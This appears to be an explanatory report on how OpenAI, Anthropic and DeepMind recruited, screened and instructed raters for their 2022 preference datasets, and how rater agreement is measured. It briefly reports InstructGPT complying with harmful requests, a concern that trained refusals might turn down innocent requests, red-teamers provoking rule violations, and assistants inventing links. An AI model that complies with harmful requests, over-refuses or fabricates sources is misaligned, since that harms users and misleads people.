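# Labeler selection, instructions and agreement in the 2022 preference datasets of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind

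## What preference labels are and how the three projects used them

Preference labels are records of people's choices between texts. A person reads a prompt (a question or instruction to a language model) and two or more responses to it, then marks the best one. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these records and use them to train language models, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks such as giving advice or summarising a text, where nobody can write a program that recognises a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better.

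Three AI companies published detailed accounts of such training in 2022. In March, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In April, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) presented Anthropic's assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In September, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) presented DeepMind's Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*.

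The papers call the people who judged responses labelers, crowdworkers, contractors or annotators. In this report, a rater is a person paid to judge model responses, and a comparison is one judgement of which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. Anyone building a preference dataset has to decide whom to hire, what to tell them, and how to interpret their disagreements. Two judges disagreed on about 23% to 37% of comparisons, depending on the project and on who the judges were.

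### From a pick to a trained model

Two earlier OpenAI papers developed the method. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) asked raters to pick the best of four texts. Early experiments had asked for an absolute score instead, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had raters choose between summaries of Reddit posts, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. The 2022 projects kept the same loop of collecting comparisons, training a model to predict them, and training a second model to produce text that the first scores highly.

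Suppose a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, one of the sample prompts from Ouyang and colleagues. The language model writes two responses, A and B, and a rater picks A. The dataset contains the prompt, both responses and the rater's choice, but not the rater's reasons. The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Anthropic's raters recorded it, but the researchers used it only to drop the weakest preferences and then gave every remaining comparison equal weight.

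A reward model then learns to predict the picks. It is a language model with a changed final layer, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score r. (Anthropic's term is "preference model".) A single score means nothing by itself, since adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions as they were. Only differences count. The reward model's predicted probability that a rater will choose A over B is

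P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, with a difference of zero giving 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that A wins 69% of the time. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, using the natural logarithm. If the rater chose B, the difference becomes −0.8, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. A reward model that scored A and B equally would have a loss of 0.69 either way. Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) writes the same function as log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)).

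Each correction in training is as large as the probability the model had given to the outcome the rater did not choose. A choice of A widens the gap between the two scores with a correction of 0.31, and a choice of B narrows it with a correction of 0.69. If 100 raters judge this pair and 69 choose A, the corrections that widen the gap total 69 × 0.31 and those that narrow it total 31 × 0.69. These totals are equal, so the scores stay where they are. A gap of 0.8 therefore represents a preference that about seven in ten raters share.

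This sum is the same whether the 31 who chose B had different tastes, misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. Some of those choices are label noise, meaning that the recorded label differs from the judgement the project wanted to capture, but the loss does not distinguish noise from taste. Real datasets also rarely hold 100 labels for one pair. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five raters to check agreement. With so few repeats, a reward model has to estimate how people would split on a pair from single choices on similar pairs.

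The formula also works for more than two responses. The predicted probability that a response wins is e^r for that response, divided by the sum of e^r over all the responses. If we added a response C with a score of 0.4 to the example above, A's chance of winning would fall from 69% to 53%, even though A's score stayed the same.

The last step trains the policy, the language model that will actually talk to users. It writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. All three projects subtracted a penalty for drifting away from a starting model. In InstructGPT's case the quantity to maximise was, in its basic form,

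r(prompt, response) − β log [π(response) / π₀(response)],

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model has had training. Projects differed on how much it mattered. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty altogether.

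The reward model replaces the raters in this last step. Anthropic ran the step on 137,000 prompts from its comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model. Raters' habits can still pass into the policy through the reward model. In the 2019 work, the summarising policy mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Ziegler and colleagues suggested as one explanation that some raters had looked for copied text as a quick way to check that a summary was accurate.

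### The three datasets

OpenAI built InstructGPT by training GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word of internet text, to do what users asked. The team hired about 40 contractors and trained policies of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. All three used 6-billion-parameter reward models, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. The comparison data covered 33,207 training prompts, of which customers of OpenAI's service had submitted 26,584 and raters had written 6,623. For each prompt, a rater ranked between 4 and 9 responses. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and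 researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly.

Anthropic wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, and it collected separate data for each aim. Raters held open-ended conversations, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models, and at every turn they chose one of two responses to continue with. In the helpfulness task they chose the better response. In the red-teaming task they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so those labels have to be reversed before training. The main, "static" dataset held 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. For a little over half of the helpfulness comparisons, the system generated several responses, most often 16, and used an early preference model to select among them. Over about five weeks Anthropic then added 22,000 "online" helpfulness comparisons, giving raters a newly trained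 policy roughly every week.

DeepMind built Sparrow for a narrower job, answering factual questions and follow-ups. Sparrow was based on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and could search the web and show raters the passage it had relied on. In one task, raters picked the best of several possible next turns in a dialogue. This produced 49,861 comparisons, of which 11,177 offered two responses, 6,034 three, 32,405 four and 245 five. DeepMind reused another 23,412 two-way comparisons from GopherCite, its earlier question-answering model. In a second task, raters tried to make Sparrow break one stated rule and then judged whether it had, which produced 14,576 dialogues. The data for the separate reward model that predicts rule violations consisted of 27,522 ratings across 23 rules, ranging from 284 on sexual aggression to 4,302 on claiming feelings or opinions.

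These totals are in different units. Ranking four responses compares six pairs and ranking nine compares 36, so InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts correspond to between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Choosing the best of four compares only three pairs, because the other three responses are not ranked against each other. Counted in pairs, Sparrow's 73,273 comparisons, including the GopherCite ones, come to roughly 145,000, about as many as Anthropic's 162,000.

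Each extra pair from the same ranking adds less information than an independent pair would, because the pairs share a prompt and a rater and reuse the same responses. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They got much better results by processing each prompt's pairs as one unit. Anthropic's comparisons are also clustered, with about four per conversation.

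### What an agreement figure means

The simplest measure of consistency is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges choose the same response. Its weakness is that people who choose at random also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

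Alpha is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would have it. Here are two invented sets of ten comparisons, one with two responses on offer and one with three:

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, first rater | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | A | B | A |
| Two responses, second rater | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | A | B |
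| Three responses, first rater | A | A | A | B | B | C | C | A | A | B |
| Three responses, second rater | A | A | A | B | B | C | C | B | C | C |

In both sets, the raters agree on the first seven comparisons and differ on the last three, so the agreement rate is 70% and the observed disagreement is 0.30. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two picks drawn at random from a set's 20 picks differ. With two responses, the picks are 11 As and 9 Bs, so this probability is 0.52 and alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.52, or 0.42. With three responses, the picks are 8 As, 6 Bs and 6 Cs, so the probability is 0.69 and alpha is 0.57.

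One rough way to picture the gap is to suppose that, in each comparison, two raters either both recognise the better response or both guess. In a large dataset with two responses per comparison, they would agree 70% of the time if they recognised the better response in 40 comparisons out of 100 and guessed in the other 60, because half of their guesses would match. With three responses, only a third of their guesses would match, so they would need to recognise the better response in 55 comparisons and guess in 45 to reach the same 70%. Real raters don't behave exactly this way, but the arithmetic is the same as alpha's when raters pick every position equally often.

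When one answer is much more common than the other, chance agreement rises. In Krippendorff's ten-item example, two observers match on six items, but 14 of their 20 answers are the same value, and alpha is only 0.095. Shuffling the order of the responses largely removes this problem from preference data, but it remains for yes-or-no questions about rules. Sparrow's raters found violations in 8% of ratings on the rule against legal advice, and two people who said "yes" at random 8% of the time would agree on 85% of dialogues.

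Neither measure shows whether the raters are right. Two people who share a mistaken shortcut agree perfectly, and alpha would be 1.

Agreement rates depend partly on how many options the labelers chose from. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves on only about 60% of comparisons, but they were choosing among four texts, where guessing gives 25%. In the 2022 projects, Anthropic's judges chose between two responses and Sparrow's among three, so their figures of about 63% and 67% are not directly comparable. The "70–75%" that people sometimes quote for the whole group of projects fits only InstructGPT's training raters.

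## Recruiting and screening the raters

The agreement rates reported in 2022 depend partly on whom each company chose as raters. OpenAI selected a small team of people whose judgements matched those of its researchers. Anthropic let a larger pool start work and kept the people who held the most sophisticated conversations. DeepMind accepted only graduates living in the UK and checked that they understood the task.

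### Who the raters were

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of raters | Upwork and Scale AI | Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork | An online crowdsourcing platform |
| Number | About 40 | About 30 "select" workers, plus a larger general group | At least 100 (in one pilot) |
| Location | Mostly the US and South or Southeast Asia | US (Mechanical Turk workers) | UK |
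| Survey respondents with a degree | 89% | 71% of select, 64% of general | 100% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% of select, 25% of general | 48% |
| White | 32% | 68% of select, 82% of general | 81% |
| Pay | 17 of 19 respondents agreed it was fair | Significantly above California's minimum wage | At least the local living wage |
| Contact with researchers | Onboarding and a shared chat room | Daily messages on Slack, for select workers | Tutorials, and comments through surveys |

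Upwork is a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI supplies labelling staff to AI developers. Mechanical Turk is Amazon's site for small online tasks and pays per task. Anthropic invited only US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the "Masters" qualification, a badge for people with a strong record on earlier tasks. Bai and colleagues also tried the site's general and international population, but spot-checks suggested that its work was considerably worse. They based the restriction to US workers on these spot-checks and did not study the difference systematically.

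The demographic figures for InstructGPT are unreliable because only 19 of about 40 raters answered the voluntary survey. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues describe the team as mostly from the US or Southeast Asia, but the nationalities reported were more varied: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe. Bangladesh is in South Asia, but the survey had no South Asian option under ethnicity, which may be why ten people chose "Southeast Asian".

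About 82% of Anthropic's select workers were between 25 and 44, compared with 59% of its general group, and 18% had no degree, compared with 35%. Selecting workers for the sophistication of their conversations might favour the better educated. But about half of the select workers came from Upwork rather than the general group, so it is unclear from the surveys whether the selection caused the difference.

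Headcounts also don't show how unevenly people contributed. At one stage, about 20 people had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. Even if those 20 contributed equally, two comparisons drawn at random would come from the same person at least 3.2% of the time (20 × 0.04²), about as often as if 31 people had each labelled an equal share. If the same proportions held for the whole static dataset of 140,000 comparisons, the 20 would have made about 5,600 choices each on average, so one person's habit, such as preferring long answers, would appear thousands of times in the training data.

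### Pay, contact and harmful content

How Anthropic paid workers affected whose judgements it collected. Upwork and Mechanical Turk each supplied about half of the select workers, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons. They volunteered for more work, and being paid per task rewarded them for finishing conversations quickly. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms with hourly pay, such as Upwork.

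Regular contact with workers helped to correct problems with pay. Anthropic raised the rate for some tasks after workers pointed out that certain models responded slowly, because the system generated many candidate responses before showing two. It also paid bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who had lost time to technical faults. OpenAI kept its team small because it wanted close communication with people who did the task full-time. Of the 19 OpenAI labelers who answered a survey, 18 found the work enjoyable and six found it repetitive.

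Contact with researchers also raises agreement among raters. When researchers answer a question about a difficult case in a shared channel, every rater who reads the answer can apply it. Some of the agreement in a close-knit team will therefore reflect the researchers' rulings rather than the raters' independent judgments.

Some raters had to read offensive text or try to provoke it. Anthropic warned its red-teamers about this and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. An independent ethics committee reviewed the design of DeepMind's study, including the pay, and raters could skip any task or rule without penalty. DeepMind also set strict limits on how many examples of each harm it would collect and on how often one person could see certain harms. It raised a limit only if raters reported no effect on their well-being.

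Glaese and colleagues also surveyed raters after tasks that involved harmful language, asking how the tasks affected their well-being compared with similar tasks without it. When raters tried to make Sparrow break a rule, 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%) reported a more negative effect. When they read and judged a finished dialogue, 13 of 209 did (6.2%). The researchers were surprised that these rates were so far below the 62.3% found in an earlier study of toxic language. They suspected that mixing harmful topics with harmless ones and letting raters skip had helped, but they did not test this.

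These survey figures may miss some of the raters who most disliked the material, because anyone who skipped a task might not have filled in the survey that followed it. Skipping protected raters less in the judging task, since they had to read the dialogue before deciding whether to skip it. Some raters wrote that they felt bad about things they had typed while trying to trick Sparrow. DeepMind then changed the instructions to say that it understood the conversations might not reflect the raters' beliefs.

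### OpenAI's screening test

InstructGPT covered a much wider range of tasks than OpenAI's earlier summarisation projects, and some of its prompts touched on sensitive topics. The researchers therefore wanted raters who could recognise harmful output and who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. They assessed candidates in four ways:

1. Candidates flagged prompts and responses that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers had labelled the same texts and measured how often the candidates agreed with them.
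2. Candidates ranked several responses to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote responses to a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced answer. The researchers scored each response from 1 to 7 and averaged the scores.
4. Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

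The fourth item substituted for demographic criteria, which OpenAI could not legally use in hiring. The company asked candidates which areas they felt able to judge and tried to assemble a team that collectively covered many of them. It had to rely on the candidates' self-assessments.

The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. These cutoffs were "soft", and the researchers made the final choice subjectively after looking at anonymised results. How hard it was to reach 75% on flagging depends on the mix of texts. If three quarters of them were harmless, a candidate who flagged nothing would have scored 75%.

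A test of this kind also has to be long enough. Suppose that the ranking test consisted of 50 two-way comparisons (the length is an assumption) and that a candidate agrees with the researchers on each one with probability p, independently of the others. Since 75% of 50 is 37.5, the candidate needs at least 38 matches. The chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(50, k) p^k (1 − p)^(50 − k), summed from k = 38 to k = 50,

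where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of 50. The table gives the result for three candidates, along with approximate figures for a test of 200 comparisons, where passing takes 150 matches.

| Candidate's true agreement with researchers | Chance of passing, 50 comparisons | Chance of passing, 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 73% | 38% | 29% |
| 80% | 81% | 97% |

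With 50 comparisons, the cutoff rejects almost one in five of the strong candidates and accepts more than a third of the 73% candidates, whose true rate is just below it. If equal numbers of the three types applied, 64% of those who passed would be from the strongest group, 30% from the middle and 5% from the weakest. Average true agreement would rise from about 73% among applicants to 77% among those hired. Their average test score would be higher than 77%, because nobody passes with less than 76%. When scores are this noisy, it makes sense to treat the cutoff as flexible and consider other evidence.

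A longer test would be less noisy, but it would still measure only agreement with the researchers. Someone who reads every response carefully but cares more about brevity than the researchers do can fail it, as can someone who clicks at random. In *Structured Like a Language Model*, a critical study of InstructGPT that draws on psychoanalysis and media theory, Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) noticed a parallel between how OpenAI compared the contractors with the researchers' own labels and how the contractors then judged the model. In their account, the researchers' judgements reach the model through the selection and instruction of contractors.

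It is also unclear how much the screening achieved. OpenAI later hired held-out labelers from the same two suppliers without a screening test, and these labelers agreed with one another more often than the screened team did.

### Sparrow's tutorials and comprehension checks

DeepMind's raters began with 5 to 10 practice tasks that the researchers had written by hand. After each task, the raters saw the correct answer and an explanation of why the experts had chosen it. The researchers then tested them with comprehension checks, examples in which the right choice should be clear to anyone who has understood the task, and used data only from raters who got at least 75% of these right. For the task of provoking rule violations, which has no single correct conversation to compare against, they instead asked simple questions about the instructions.

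OpenAI and DeepMind both used a 75% cutoff, but on different tasks. OpenAI's candidates had to match the researchers on ordinary comparisons, including close calls, while DeepMind's raters had to get clear cases right, which mostly tests attention.

Screening with clear cases takes far fewer items. Suppose there are eight checks with three options each (again an assumed number), and passing therefore takes six correct answers. A candidate who guesses would pass about 2% of the time, and one with a 95% chance of getting each check right would pass 99% of the time. The 50 comparisons above separate candidates much less sharply.

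However, these checks don't test how a rater handles difficult comparisons. Glaese and colleagues described agreement on the preferred response as fairly low, even after the tutorials and checks. If the checks worked as intended, misunderstanding the task probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

### Why Anthropic judged the writing

Anthropic began by letting Masters workers talk to its models. The researchers then read samples of conversations from the roughly 20 most prolific workers, looking for sophistication and variety, and added those who did well to the list of select workers. They vetted people from Upwork in a similarly light way. They did not filter raters by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, but they did ban a small number of workers whose data was very poor.

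Bai and colleagues screened raters by their writing because they conjectured that people who wrote well and drew the AI into more interesting discussions would probably also be better judges of its responses. Reading a few conversations was also easier than checking labels. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be worth as much for the money as a smaller one with intensive checks. Anthropic's raters also wrote the human half of every conversation, so dull prompts would have produced a dull dataset.

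Anthropic's researchers also tried more conventional checks. In the usual method, researchers carefully label a small set of "golden" items and mix them into every rater's work. They also give some ordinary items to several raters, then compare each person's labels with the golden labels and with those of colleagues. This method requires different people to label the same items, but Anthropic's raters each made up their own conversation as they went along, and the resulting quality measures were too noisy to be useful.

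Next, the researchers asked raters to review each other's conversations. A reviewer rated each pair of responses that the original author had compared, as well as the conversation as a whole. Agreement between author and reviewer was a poor measure of the conversation's quality, mainly because it depended on the topic. As conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between the responses became harder, so authors who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Anthropic was also updating its models frequently, so the comparisons kept changing.

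Screening authors by how often they agree with reviewers can be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that authors and reviewers agree on 80% of comparisons about easy topics and 60% about hard ones, whoever the author is. An author who spends four fifths of the time on easy topics will score 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%, while an equally careful author with the opposite mix will score 64%. A cutoff of 75% would keep the first author and exclude the second, which would remove most of the hard conversations from the dataset.

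Finally, Bai and colleagues considered using workers' scores as reviewers to estimate how well they wrote conversations. These scores agreed poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks of the workers' conversations. This is some evidence against the conjecture behind Anthropic's selection, since people who wrote good conversations did not reliably score well when they judged other people's. However, the reviewing scores were noisy, which limits what the comparison can show. The researchers expected to find better methods later, and noted that they had trained a successful assistant without sophisticated controls.

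Evidence from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project also suggests that strict filtering may not help. After collecting the data, the researchers tried leaving out workers with lower agreement rates, and the reward model did not improve. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them still worked better than dropping them. A likely reason is that a rater who is right somewhat more often than chance still adds information.

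The project had already put recruits through paid training, kept only those who met a minimum for speed and agreement, and fired its lowest performers. The result therefore shows that filtering a decent team further did not help, but it does not show what would happen without screening.

### Whose preferences the pools represent

Ouyang and colleagues discuss whose preferences InstructGPT follows. They name the raters first, then the researchers, who wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Customers, who wrote most of the prompts, might want something different from what their own users want. A company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks. The raters could not see where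 a response would be used. Ouyang and colleagues state that the team does not represent everyone whom the models affect, and they do not claim that the raters, researchers or customers were the right people to ask.

Even a randomly selected team could be too small to represent minority groups reliably. If OpenAI had drawn 40 people at random from a population, a group making up 5% of that population would have had two members on the team on average, and none at all 13% of the time. With 20 people, the chance of having none rises to 36%. When such a group does have members on the team, they label only a small share of the prompts, so their views appear in the reward model's training data only as occasional disagreement.

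OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues point out that collecting several would help identify the questions on which raters disagree, where a single model is unlikely to suit everyone. They also doubt that the average preference is always the right target. They suggest it might be better to give raters from a minority group more weight on text that mainly affects that group.

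The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original 40 labelers did, so the model was not simply fitted to their preferences. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and the result does not extend to people who would not take this kind of job.

Sparrow's pool was probably larger and covered a wider range of ages, but it was narrower in other ways. The raters were UK residents with a degree and English as their first language, and 81% were white. They also judged whether dialogues broke the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions and attacks on someone's identity. People who are often the target of such remarks might judge subtle cases differently, and a pool like this would include few of them.

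### Rater pools in 2025 and 2026

More recent projects have recruited much more widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers balanced the sample in each country by age, gender and ethnicity. They also had at least ten people judge the same responses for more than 2,500 prompts, which addresses OpenAI's complaint about single labels.

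Their work also shows that recruiting a broader pool is not enough. The team surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose among four responses to each everyday prompt. The researchers had prepared three of the four to reflect different values, such as a religious or a secular outlook. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English responses clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

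Raters can only choose from the responses they see. When a model produced four responses by the usual independent random sampling, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average, so a religious rater would usually have had no religious answer to pick. Asking a model to write four responses together, with diverse values, raised that figure to 60%. The 2022 projects mostly sampled responses from their own models, so hiring more varied raters might have changed their data less than one would expect.

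InstructGPT's labeler survey found one Indian and one Brazilian. Even international datasets can lean heavily towards a few countries. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another global dataset, makes this criticism of PRISM, an earlier collection of preferences from many countries. Community Alignment does better. When the *PLURAL* researchers kept only its participant-written prompts, they still had 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil.

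The platforms limit what researchers can do about this. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study in several languages, recruited people through Prolific, a site for research participants. Education levels among the available participants differed by language, and the researchers could not balance them at scale because the site had too few Chinese participants. They also note that many Prolific workers have experience evaluating AI and creating data for it, so they may behave differently from ordinary users.

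Raters can now also hand the work to a chatbot, which was hardly a concern when the three companies collected their data, before the release of ChatGPT. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes and pasting, and looked for signs that a language model had helped with at least one written answer. They suspected this of fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, although all participants had approval ratings above 98%. Other estimates vary widely. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

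Xu and Malkin had only about 50 people in each version of the survey and could not confirm their suspicions of chatbot use, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the gap between the platforms is too large to dismiss. Their survey also asked for written answers, and raters who only have to choose between two responses have less reason to use a chatbot.

Today, Anthropic's method would be more vulnerable than the others to raters who use language models, because Anthropic selected people for their writing and got about 80% of its data from Mechanical Turk. The answers that Xu and Malkin suspected a language model had written were longer and more detailed than the rest, so a quick spot-check could favour people who had not written their own messages. OpenAI's test of written responses would have the same weakness. Simple attention checks offer little protection, because language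 models can pass them.

Attempts to stop crowd workers from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no suspected cases, but there had been few to begin with. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, and the quality of the answers fell. They recommend recording keystrokes and including questions and instructions aimed at AI.

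Companies can also collect labels from the people who use the product. According to *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), major AI companies employ full-time annotators, but ChatGPT also sometimes asks users which of two responses is better. Users know best what they meant by their questions, whereas OpenAI's raters in 2022 had to guess what customers wanted. But users have no reason to choose carefully, and golden questions don't work here because the company cannot decide what users ask or make them answer the same question twice.

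Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If careful people prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user whose attentiveness is η (from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care) will choose it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

With μ at 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. Given enough choices from each user, a company can estimate η and discard the labels of inattentive users.

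The main analysis assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. Suppose one user's questions are so hard that careful people would prefer the stronger model only 52% of the time. Even if this user were fully attentive, the formula with μ set to 0.7 would estimate their attentiveness at 0.1, and the company would discard their labels. Anthropic's peer reviews had a similar flaw, since people who raised difficult topics received low scores. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, which would require a way to tell hard questions from easy ones.

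## Writing the instructions

Even attentive raters need to know what "better" means when one response is useful but partly wrong and the other is accurate but too cautious to be much help. OpenAI wrote definitions and tie-breaking rules for these cases. Anthropic gave its raters advice and examples but mostly left the choice to them. DeepMind added questions about specific rules.

### OpenAI's definitions and tie-breakers

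Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the instructions for their final evaluations, in which raters judged the output of finished models. OpenAI also posted a longer document online, which it also describes as instructions for final evaluations. When raters labelled the training data, they followed a different order of priorities, and the paper only summarises what they were told.

For the final evaluations, raters first had to work out what the user wanted, whether from an explicit request, a few examples or the opening lines of a text. They then judged the responses on three criteria:

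| Criterion | Definition | Examples of good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Follows the user's intention and helps with the task | Answers the question the user meant to ask; asks for clarification if the request is too confusing; doesn't ramble; doesn't assume that "football" means American football |
| Truthful | Gives accurate information and doesn't mislead | Adds no invented details to a summary; rejects the premise when asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail |
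| Harmless | Causes no physical, psychological or social harm, and no damage to property, the environment or institutions people depend on | Doesn't denigrate groups; gives no bad real-world advice; includes sexual or violent content only on request |

When the criteria conflicted, raters usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could prefer a less truthful or less harmless response only if it met three conditions:

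1. It was much more helpful than the other response.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task did not seem to belong to a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

If two responses were about equally helpful but had different faults, OpenAI told raters to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people whom the task would affect most, and to mark a tie if they couldn't tell. For other borderline cases, it told them to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

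Words such as "much" and "slightly" leave a lot to the rater's judgment. Two raters can apply the three conditions correctly and still disagree because only one considers an error minor. All 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but the training raters disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons.

The customer-assistant question also puts the rater in the place of the person who made the request, so it gives little weight to harm to anyone else.

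Raters also gave each response a quality score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it invented facts or contained violence. OpenAI dropped an early question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because raters had to speculate about how someone would use the text. For example, a toxic paragraph does harm in a chatbot but could help someone build a filter for toxic language. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones about the content itself.

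Even short instructions are hard to keep consistent. In a separate task, raters judged how toxic a continuation was and how plausibly it followed from the text before it. OpenAI's instructions first put plausibility on a scale from 0 to 2, then defined it on a scale from 1 to 7, and later gave 2 as the score of a plausible continuation. On the seven-point scale, 2 is the second-worst score. Raters had to guess what OpenAI meant, though they could probably guess correctly.

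### Different priorities in training and evaluation

InstructGPT's raters prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data. In the final evaluations, they prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness because, Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "this is what we really care about".

The team did not use the second order in training because it would have required them to decide when the model should refuse a request, and they left that for later work. Customers' applications carry different levels of risk, so one refusal policy would not suit them all. A model that had learned to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

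The order of priorities matters because the reward model learns from it. If one response carries out a harmful request and the other refuses, a rater who puts helpfulness first will usually pick the one that complies. Training then makes compliance more common. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that the models usually followed instructions even when this could lead to harm. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

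This result doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling instructions. A model that gets better at following requests in general will also get better at following harmful ones, and the team did not train a second model on labels that put harmlessness first.

The change of priority probably affected only a minority of labels. More than half of the prompts asked for ideas or for creative or other open-ended writing, where the criteria seldom conflict. Raters marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content. But helpfulness and truthfulness can conflict on many other prompts, such as when a fluent summary contains an invented detail.

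The evaluation results therefore measure InstructGPT against a somewhat different standard from the one its reward model learned. OpenAI used the same team to label training data and carry out its main evaluations, so some raters may have kept applying the earlier priorities.

### Anthropic's lighter guidance

Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method, not to define "helpful" and "harmless". They expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. A long rulebook would have replaced some of those intuitions with the researchers' own.

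A pop-up gave raters the basic instructions and stayed available during the task. For the helpfulness task, it linked to a page with longer explanations and examples. The select workers also got advice on Slack.

On the longer page, Anthropic asked raters to choose the more helpful and honest response, and compared a good assistant to a friend or an expert on the subject. Someone who describes a painful personal situation may want empathy, while someone with a practical question usually wants a short answer. If both responses had serious problems, raters were to choose a button near the middle of the preference scale. Anthropic discarded comparisons with the weakest preference, so raters could keep a bad pair out of the training data.

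In one example, a user asks how much flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. Anthropic called a response that gives a price of $317 "terrible", because the assistant cannot look up fares. A response that admits this and stops there is good, but Anthropic preferred one that also estimates a few hundred dollars, based on a distance of roughly 2,000 miles. The cities are a little over 700 miles apart, so the preferred answer contained a factual error.

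The same page told raters to fact-check specific claims and to be very suspicious of web links, since the assistant often invented them. But Bai and colleagues write that they did not expect raters to do much fact-checking. Raters often preferred responses with links that didn't work, according to the paper, even though opening a link is about the easiest check there is.

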